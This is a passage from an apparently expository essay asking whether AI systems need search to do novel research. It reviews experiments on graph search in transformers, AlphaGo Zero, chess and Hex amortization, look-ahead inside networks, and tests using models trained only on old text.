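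They acknowledge that their claims concern the worst case. A parallel method might solve most of the cases that occur in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For example, an engineer rarely needs the position of every particle in a gas if the pressure and temperature are known. Where an exact simulation is necessary, a model that can write and run a program can have the computer carry out the sequence of steps.

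Nobody has shown where research problems fall in this classification. The theory applies only to families of questions with definite answers and a measure of input length, and "find a better battery material" has neither. We can define some parts of the work precisely, such as simulating a given molecule, but knowing how hard those parts are doesn't establish how hard it is to choose the molecule.

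Serial computation is also different from search. Someone tracking the five cups must take many steps in sequence but never compares alternatives. Trying every setting of a lock is search, but a million people with identical locks could try a million settings at once. So a problem can require many sequential steps without requiring search, and a bound on depth doesn't rule out search within a forward pass.

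### Whether training finds a search procedure

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn, through training, a search procedure that their architecture could run. They gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between points, a start and a goal. In a single pass, the model had to name the next point on a route to the goal. The difficulty of a case depends on its lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps the model has to explore to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

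Performance depended heavily on the choice of training graphs. Simple random graphs mostly have a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did badly at a lookahead of five, even though its training data included some cases that hard. The researchers then built a balanced set in which every lookahead was equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples, with graphs of up to 41 points, became almost perfect on new graphs. A model trained only on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

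Saparov and his co-authors then examined the computation inside the trained models. For each point, the network stores a set of other points reachable from that point. Each layer merges these sets, so if point 1 reaches point 3 and point 3 reaches point 5, the network records that point 1 reaches point 5. The sets can double in size at every layer. This is inner search, since the network computes a route for whatever start and goal it receives, but the search isn't general-purpose.

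When eight-layer models were trained on 236 million examples, the fraction of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the maximum graph size grew. Larger networks didn't reliably do better on graphs of 31 points. Other models were trained to search in written steps, either by following one branch and backtracking at dead ends or by repeatedly choosing a visited point and then an unvisited neighbour. Three or four layers were enough to learn these tasks, but the models still had more trouble as graphs grew. Larger networks didn't reduce the compute needed for learning in tests with up to 35 points for the first method and 45 for the second.

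Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers won't learn to solve the search task through standard training. That is a broad conclusion to draw from such small networks, many of which represented each token with only 16 numbers per layer. They acknowledge that much larger models or a different order of training examples might do better.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for failures of this kind. They studied a simplified transformer that has to decide which points in a network are connected. With L layers and no negative weights, it can handle distances of up to 3^L steps, or nine steps with two layers. Training examples within that limit strengthen the correct algorithm, while examples beyond it strengthen a heuristic of guessing that two points are connected if both have many connections.

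In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random 20-point graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs. It failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten points, although connected points in those graphs were never more than nine steps apart. The model learned the algorithm when it was trained only on graphs that weren't too deep for it. This supports part of Vendrov's argument about limited computation, because the model learned a heuristic when some training graphs required more search than it could fit. It also shows that training can produce search within the network's limits.

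In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that, under an idealized form of training, a two-layer transformer that writes out its steps learns to follow branches and backtrack on graphs it has never seen. They also show that, with suitable weights, a k-layer model can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before writing each step, which is 129 steps for ten layers. Their learning proof requires carefully chosen examples of correct search, and Ye and colleagues' remedy requires knowing which examples are too deep for the model. Researchers can meet both requirements for graphs because they know the right algorithm and can generate unlimited examples, but nobody has a comparable training set for scientific research.

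## Experiments on games and puzzles, with search and without

The strongest Go and chess programs combine a neural network that evaluates positions with a search program that calls the network many times before each move. Researchers can turn off the search, let the network choose moves by itself, and measure how much worse it plays. This comparison is hard to make elsewhere, because in most work nobody can separate search from everything else or measure how much worse the results would be without it.

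### AlphaGo Zero without its search

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program from 2017 that learned entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how a method called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't visited. At every step it takes the move $a$ from position $s$ with the highest value of

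$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. Early simulations mostly follow the moves the network rates as probable. The second term for a move shrinks each time the search tries it, so later simulations depend more on $Q$. In a match, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

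Silver and colleagues held a tournament with five seconds per move. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, which always played its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. The difference between two Elo ratings gives an expected score per game, which for the network alone against the full program is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(5185-3055)/400}} \approx \frac{1}{211{,}000}.$$

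The paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, but it also equates a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning, which is correct only with 10. Nobody played 200,000 games, so the estimate of one win in about that many is extrapolated from results among programs of different strengths.

AlphaGo Zero's network was still a good player without search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 while searching on 176 graphics processors. By the same formula, the network alone would score about 37% against it.

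The gap of 2,130 points reflects a large difference in computation as well as the value of search. The network alone makes one forward pass per move, while five seconds of search probably allows thousands. Using the same computation another way, such as to run a much larger network, might have closed part of the gap.

Search was also part of the network's training. For every position in its practice games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations and turned the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which were usually much better than the network's own probabilities, $p$. Training then adjusted the weights $\theta$ to reduce

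$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the network's predicted result and $z$ is the actual one. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the winner, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, which gave the network better probabilities to copy. DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming "its own teacher".

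This is amortization, since training has adjusted the network to match the results of many searches. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) formalizes the process as a slow program that plays a game using tree search, then returns the search's move probabilities for the first position and the game's winner.

### Chess without a search tree

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess by copying a program that searches. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates, the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. The researchers then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these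 estimates.

To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest estimate. This is a very shallow search in the broad sense, because it compares candidates, but the program never plays out the opponent's replies.

The largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast) games against humans on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain this result.

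The network's Lichess rating was 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games that programs play on, that the two ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. The 2,895 rating also involved a little search. In clearly won positions, the network gave several moves nearly the same value and sometimes moved aimlessly instead of finishing the game. When its five best moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%, Stockfish was used to check the position and choose among them.

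Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. Both use a policy network, which gives move probabilities, and a value network, which predicts the result. The table compares each network without search to a player that searches. The expected scores are calculated from the ratings using the formula above.

| Network on its own | Rating | Opponent with search | Rating | Network's expected score |
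|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 1,777 | AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 1.8% |
| AlphaZero, value | 1,992 | AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 6.0% |
| Leela, policy | 2,292 | Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 3.7% |
| Leela, value | 2,418 | Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 7.4% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest model | 2,299 | Stockfish, 50 ms per move | 2,711 | 8.5% |

These losses are much smaller than the one in Go, but the search was also much smaller. In every case, a network that had learned from search still lost badly to a player that searched.

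Larger models and more training data both improved the copy of Stockfish. Adding layers to a model of fixed total size helped only up to about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the gap with Stockfish. They were trying to copy a search algorithm, not to build the strongest possible player. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, makes the same distinction.

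### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training is needed to replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He then took snapshots of models trained on the 9×9 board and varied the size of their search from 1 to 512 positions.

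With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until it was searching only a single position. For example, if a program examines 512 positions per move and the compute needed to evaluate each one stays the same, ten times the training would reduce the number to about 34, and a hundred times the training would reduce it to about two.

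Jones had expected play to require much less computation than training, and he was surprised by how much of one it took to replace the other. His explanation is that search during play only has to find a good move for the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

A hundredfold increase in training makes sense if the network will go on to play millions of games, just as it makes sense for a navigation company to prepare shortcuts for a road map that drivers will use all year. A research problem, however, usually has to be solved only once. Amortization can still help with parts of the problem that recur across many projects, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic, but it is poorly suited to the parts that are unique to one project.

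Training compute also rises steeply with board size. The minimum compute for perfect play grew sevenfold each time Jones enlarged the board by one row and column. If that continued, perfect play on a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. These are small games, however, and Jones could train a perfect 9×9 player in under three hours on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, though this doesn't establish that training and search trade off at the same rate in those games.

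### The teacher problem

All these networks learned from a program that searched. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search, Ruoss and colleagues' from Stockfish, and Jones's from a tree search of 64 positions. The experiments therefore show that search can happen before the network is used, but not that a network could become this strong without search at any stage.

Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs a strong source of answers, and that the trained network is unlikely to do much better than that source. For chess, they could use Stockfish, but no existing program can estimate a half-finished research project's chance of success after each possible next experiment.

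Language models already learn from human research, which contains the results of a great deal of search by people. But a paper usually describes the approach that worked and omits most of the ones that failed. It rarely evaluates every option the researchers had at each stage, as Stockfish did for every legal move. Silver and colleagues also found a disadvantage in copying people. They trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human Go players. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. AlphaGo Zero eventually preferred some corner sequences that human players hadn't known.

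An AI system could also teach itself research the way AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. Developers already do something similar with reasoning models, language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes such a model as guiding a search over possible chains. Where a program can check the final answer, training can then reinforce the chains that led to correct answers.

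Training a network on the results of its own search depends on an independent check. AlphaGo Zero's search can make mistakes, but the rules of Go determine who wins each practice game, so bad evaluations eventually lead to losses and training corrects them. If the network also graded the outcomes, the search would tend to find plans that the network overrates, and training would reinforce the error. In research, experiments can provide the independent check.

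### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network trained to copy a searcher might learn many heuristics that usually lead to the same move, or it might learn a smaller search that runs inside the forward pass. Playing strength alone doesn't show which it has learned, so researchers have to examine the network's internal computation.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million weights, trained on the search results of an earlier model. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can examine the internal numbers, called activations, that it computes for each square.

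Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and removed any that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics were probably enough for those. They also removed puzzles that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In a typical one, White sacrifices a knight, Black takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. They count Black's reply as a move, so the rook move is the third.

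Their first experiment used activation patching. They changed the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, in a way that altered Leela's move but had little effect on the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela's move became much worse, the replaced activations had carried information that the move depended on.

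The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest reduction from any other square was only 0.55.

The second experiment tested attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. One head often carried information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the single number controlling that transfer to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In over a tenth of the puzzles, this one change cut the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5. Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. Blocking the heads that would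 show what the third move accomplishes lowered the log odds by at least that much in 60% of the puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model, to read information from the activations. It identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

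This is good evidence that the network computes future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues don't call this search, because they followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Even if this counts as search inside the network, it isn't general-purpose, since nobody has shown that the network can plan toward any goal except playing good chess.

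### When learned habits override the look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move, but the final layers replaced it with a wrong one. About 46% of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate.

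Repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles gave similar but smaller effects, so the look-ahead was still working. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had given the late layers a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same adjustment let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed, but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference is sometimes useful.

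They also ran the search that Leela's developers use to produce training data, and it preferred the correct move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. The positions had most likely never come up in training, but the search could solve them without prior examples. The network had learned to choose moves in a way that works in ordinary games but fails in rare positions where the right move looks dangerous.

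This may be the most informative chess result on whether novel work requires search, because a network trained to imitate a search fails in unfamiliar positions where the search itself succeeds. However, most of the experiments used one network, and puzzle collections contain far more sacrifices than normal games.

### Planning in Sokoban and in verse

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network, which feeds its results back through the same layers. Vendrov thought this kind of recursion would favour search.

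Taufeeque and colleagues found an internal representation of a plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. The plan becomes longer and better during the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes spends those steps walking in circles, which gives it extra computation before a push it can't undo, and the researchers show that training rewards this. They also extended the network to puzzles much larger than those it had trained on.

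Solving larger puzzles is evidence that a network isn't using a stored list of responses. A network that represents one plan may not compare several, but it could still count as searching under the broader definition if it works out a solution in parts. Thomas Bush and colleagues also reported planning in a Sokoban agent in 2025, and Sandmann and colleagues count that result among those showing that a learned algorithm affects a network's output.

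Similar findings in language models would bear more directly on research, because these models aren't trained on a single game with a single goal. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied the commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace how features inside the model influence each other and the output. When the model writes rhymed verse, it represents a word for the end of the line before writing the words that lead up to it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model uses this word as a goal to shape the words in between, so it is planning beyond the next token. But the plan covers only one line of verse, far less than a research project requires.

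### Arithmetic and Othello

Some networks solve problems without the general procedure that a person might expect. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. Sandmann and colleagues contrast this result with the evidence for learned algorithms. For 47 + 38, for example, one rule might indicate that the answer is in the eighties and another that it ends in 5. Together they give 85, so the model could answer without adding the columns and carrying the one.

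This result says little about search in particular, because a network that had learned the usual recipe for addition wouldn't be comparing alternatives either.

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without being given the board or the rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that researchers could still read the complete board from its activations. When they edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

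The model keeps track of the game, but as Jenner and colleagues point out, that isn't the same as planning, because following the current board requires no look-ahead. The editing experiments also don't show how the model computes its board. It could use one general procedure to update every square, or hundreds of separate rules that each cover a common situation.

Negative results are also hard to interpret. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that a network might search over something other than complete solutions. A chess network could search for threats that any good plan must deal with, and a probe for candidate moves would miss this. Probes can also give false positives. A probe for king safety may really be detecting the number of pieces on the board, because the two are often correlated. Experiments that change the activations, as in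 the Leela and Sokoban studies, are less prone to this error than probes alone.

### From games to research

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they gave AlphaGo Zero, which is a good guide to what research lacks. The program had the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the legal moves and the position after each one, and try a line of play without a real board. It also had a rule for scoring finished games. Scoring took some care even in Go, because the usual human rules don't give a clear score until the players have settled who controls which territory. During training, Silver and colleagues used a different rule that a computer can always apply.

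A biologist doesn't have a complete list of possible experiments or an exact way to calculate their results. Simulators exist for some problems, but a search that relies on a flawed one can find plans that succeed only because of the flaws. The goal may also be unclear. A drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, and a theory can fit all the existing data and still be wrong.

Games also allow more practice than laboratory research does. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. A laboratory that completed one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to run as many.

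Learned shortcuts also depend on the kind of problem staying the same. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but *Searching for Search* notes that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Finding a better opening doesn't change the rules of chess, but in research a new instrument or a surprising result can change which questions are worth asking and which rules of thumb still work.

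Some research is closer to a game because a proof checker or test suite can verify the result. A system can then make millions of attempts and learn from the successful ones, so the results from Go and chess should transfer best to these areas. But these tools check only whether a result is correct, and somebody still has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

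## Tests that keep the answer out of the training data

A language model that explains general relativity well may only be repeating what it has read. To test whether a model could work out the theory itself, researchers would need one that has never read about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects an AI system to pass within the next decade, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026).

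Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing models on a discovery too recent for them to know about. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) later proposed giving a system the problems that led to a breakthrough, such as special relativity in 1905, and the knowledge available beforehand.

Rediscovery is convenient to test because the examiners already know the answer. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that a decisive observation may come years after a new physical theory. Astronomers first confirmed a prediction of general relativity in 1919, when they measured starlight bending near the Sun. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a theory of quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra drew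 mixed reactions in late 2026.

### Zahavy's case against language models

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models would fail Hassabis's test. He starts from three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as in calculating an orbit from the law of gravity. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Abduction proposes a cause for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't invent a cause that has no precedent in language.

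His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Induction improves a theory by reducing its errors, and Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known errors.
2. Deduction works out what follows from a theory's basic assumptions, so it can't supply those assumptions.
3. Einstein found his key assumption by imagining what a person would feel in an unusual physical situation.
4. A language model works only with text and has no physical experience to draw on.

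The key assumption is the equivalence principle. In Newton's theory, a falling body obeys

$$m_i\,a = m_g\,g,$$

where $m_i$ is the mass that resists acceleration, $m_g$ is the mass that gravity pulls on, $g$ is the strength of gravity and $a$ is the body's acceleration. If the two masses are equal, everything falls at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed that they are equal to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why. Einstein imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing.

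Zahavy concedes that a language model could notice that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's absolute time, and could propose a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, it could plausibly derive his final equations. He thinks it might even have saved Einstein two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because of a false assumption about static gravitational fields. Zahavy suggests that a system could find such a mistake by searching through different subsets of the assumptions.

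### Whether Einstein's step had a precedent

Newton's theory had one known error. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicts, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers had known this for decades and blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, so the error didn't point clearly to a new theory of space and time. But by Zahavy's own account, the failure to explain Mercury's orbit was later part of the evidence against Einstein's 1913 theory, and in November 1915 his new equations gave the correct value.

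An AI system trained only to reduce prediction errors would have gained little by replacing Newton's theory. But a system could have a different target, such as resolving the conflict between Newton's and Maxwell's theories. Zahavy considers this conflict Einstein's real motive and thinks a model could have found it.

Most of the ingredients of general relativity also existed already. The physicist Ernst Mach had influenced Einstein's view that observers who aren't accelerating should have no special status. Maxwell had shown what a field theory looks like, Grossmann knew the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein took his description of matter and energy from Max von Laue. The equivalence principle was based on the known law that all bodies fall alike, to which Einstein said his idea gave "deep physical meaning."

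The step recombined known ingredients, but knowing them wasn't enough. Physicists had known since Galileo and Newton that bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass, yet none of them had treated gravity and acceleration as the same thing. Somebody had to see that this familiar coincidence needed an explanation, and Zahavy is right that neither fitting data nor proving theorems does this automatically.

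Zahavy's claim about physical sensation is less convincing. Einstein reported that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but that doesn't mean the idea could only have come from imagined sensations. A few sentences can describe the accelerating box, and a system could notice from them that objects fall the same way in the box as in a gravitational field. Zahavy ran no experiment to rule this out. He also proposes giving AI simulated worlds to act in, but only for the physical sciences.

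Zahavy's argument does not clearly support either side of the dispute between interpolation and search. He says Einstein did not find general relativity by searching over symbols. Yet he compares thought experiments to a method DeepMind has used in chess and mathematics, in which a system invents variations of a problem and learns to solve them. Imagining situations until one is revealing is search in the broad sense, even if the situations are physical scenes rather than symbols.

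### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can't run Hassabis's test by telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, so it discusses models trained from scratch on old text.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) describes the experiment in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and even gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment. He hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it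 didn't develop the suggestion. It usually failed, producing plausible-sounding physics in the style of the period without connecting the phenomena.

Hla published his models as GPT-1900. They have 3.29 billion weights, and he trained the standard version on 22 billion tokens. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for one of these models, that training text includes some material from after 1900. Hla therefore also trained a stricter version.

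He trained some versions further on physics contradictions. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain observations such as radioactive decay. This is useful practice, but somebody who knows modern physics chose the observations. A scientist in 1900 also had to work out which of many unexplained results were important.

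In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford describe a larger model called Talkie, which has 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936.

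So far, they have reported a simpler test in which old-text models write short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The prompt contains a few example programs, and a model gets 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models do far worse than models trained on the web, but slowly improve with scale. Their correct programs are all one-liners or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and his co-authors think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It could also be a lucky edit, since the model had many attempts and a test picked out the one that worked.

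Later knowledge leaked into Talkie too. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but the model still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Some old documents have wrong dates, and others contain modern introductions or footnotes. The researchers also used ratings from a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make Talkie better at conversation, and they say this inevitably influenced Talkie's behaviour.

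### Why the failures are hard to interpret

These models are weak even on text from their own period. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how well several of them predict text from before and after their cutoff dates, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Model | Weights | Cutoff | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
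| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1, a modern model | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

The comparison between models is rough because the texts on either side of each cutoff differ, but GPT-1900 needs about 70% more bits than Llama to encode text from before its own cutoff. Poor scans are part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%.

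GPT-1900's failure is weak evidence about larger models, because nobody would expect a modern model with three billion weights to invent a new theory of gravity. Multiplying weights by tokens gives a rough measure of training compute, and by that measure Talkie used about 47 times as much as GPT-1900. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, which they think would be enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT from 2022. Such a model would still be much less capable than the models of 2026.

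The tests also left little room for search. The stricter GPT-1900 model can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, while Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915. A better version of Hassabis's test would use a model that can reason at length, and would start with easier discoveries. If a model can't rediscover anything from the decade after its cutoff, its failure on general relativity isn't surprising.

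### Good predictions from the wrong law

Learning a law from plentiful data should be easier than Einstein's task. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted the orbits well, but the force law they recovered from it wasn't Newton's, in which the force between two bodies is

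$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Zhang reports that in July 2026 Mullainathan and colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong.

A wrong law can give good predictions. Suppose a planet's distance from its star varies only between 1 and 1.1 units, and the true force is $1/r^2$. The straight line $1 - 1.736(r-1)$ stays within 1% of the true force over that range. At a distance of 2 units, the true force is an attraction of 0.25, but the line gives a repulsion of 0.74. Another planet at a different distance would need a different line. A network that learns a separate approximation for each kind of orbit can score very well without learning a law that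 works everywhere.

The result is a clear case of interpolation predicting well but failing at science. But the network had learned to predict positions, and its training did little to favor one simple law over several complicated approximations. Methods that search for formulas have done better. Zahavy mentions AI Physicist, a 2019 program that rediscovered conservation laws from simulated motion. Mullainathan proposes judging AI theories by their simplicity and how much they explain, as well as by their predictions. He also thinks AI is capable of new concepts. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and he considers the disproof a real conceptual advance.

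### Facts that appear once

A model might also make discoveries by guessing well near the edge of what it knows. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues connect a model's chance of doing this to the facts that appear exactly once in its training data, which they call monofacts.

The idea comes from a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If she had seen every species many times, a new one would be unlikely. In the same way, a high share of monofacts suggests that many true statements are still missing from the data.

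An earlier theory by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this method to explain why language models state falsehoods. It treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no chance of discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume a frontier of plausible statements, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Beyond the frontier, almost everything is false. If the model's probabilities match the real frequencies closely and the dataset is large, their two main theorems reduce to

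$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,\mu \;\le\; D \;\le\; \beta\,\mu.$$

Here $D$ is the expected probability that the model's output is a discovery, $\mu$ is the share of monofacts, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall beyond the frontier. For example, if 20% of the examples are monofacts, frontier statements have a 10% to 50% chance of being true, and half of the model's new statements fall beyond the frontier, then between 1% and 10% of its output should be discoveries. The model would also produce between one and nine falsehoods on the frontier for every discovery.

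To test the theory, the researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on equally sized datasets in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0% to 100%. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of a crystal structure with the composition hidden. It had to give the exact formula of a material that entered a public database after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In the genomics task, it had to find a single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a specified activity in three cell types.

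In both tasks and both models, more monofacts led to more discoveries. The models made substantially more discoveries with sixteen attempts at each problem than with one, and longer reasoning also helped, but the trend remained. Falsehoods increased along with discoveries when the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the database version it had trained on. When they repeated the training data three or five times, the trend disappeared. Training on DNA alone didn't give a model a general ability to discover materials.

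Uzunoglu and colleagues also checked whether the effect of monofacts was simply due to greater variety. They fixed the number of element combinations at 5,000 in a dataset of 10,000 examples, and discoveries still rose with the share of monofacts. But the number of examples per combination also changed, from two for every combination with no monofacts to one each for 4,000 combinations and six each for the other 1,000 with 40% monofacts. The model might have learned from the six examples how formulas vary within a combination, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of monofacts.

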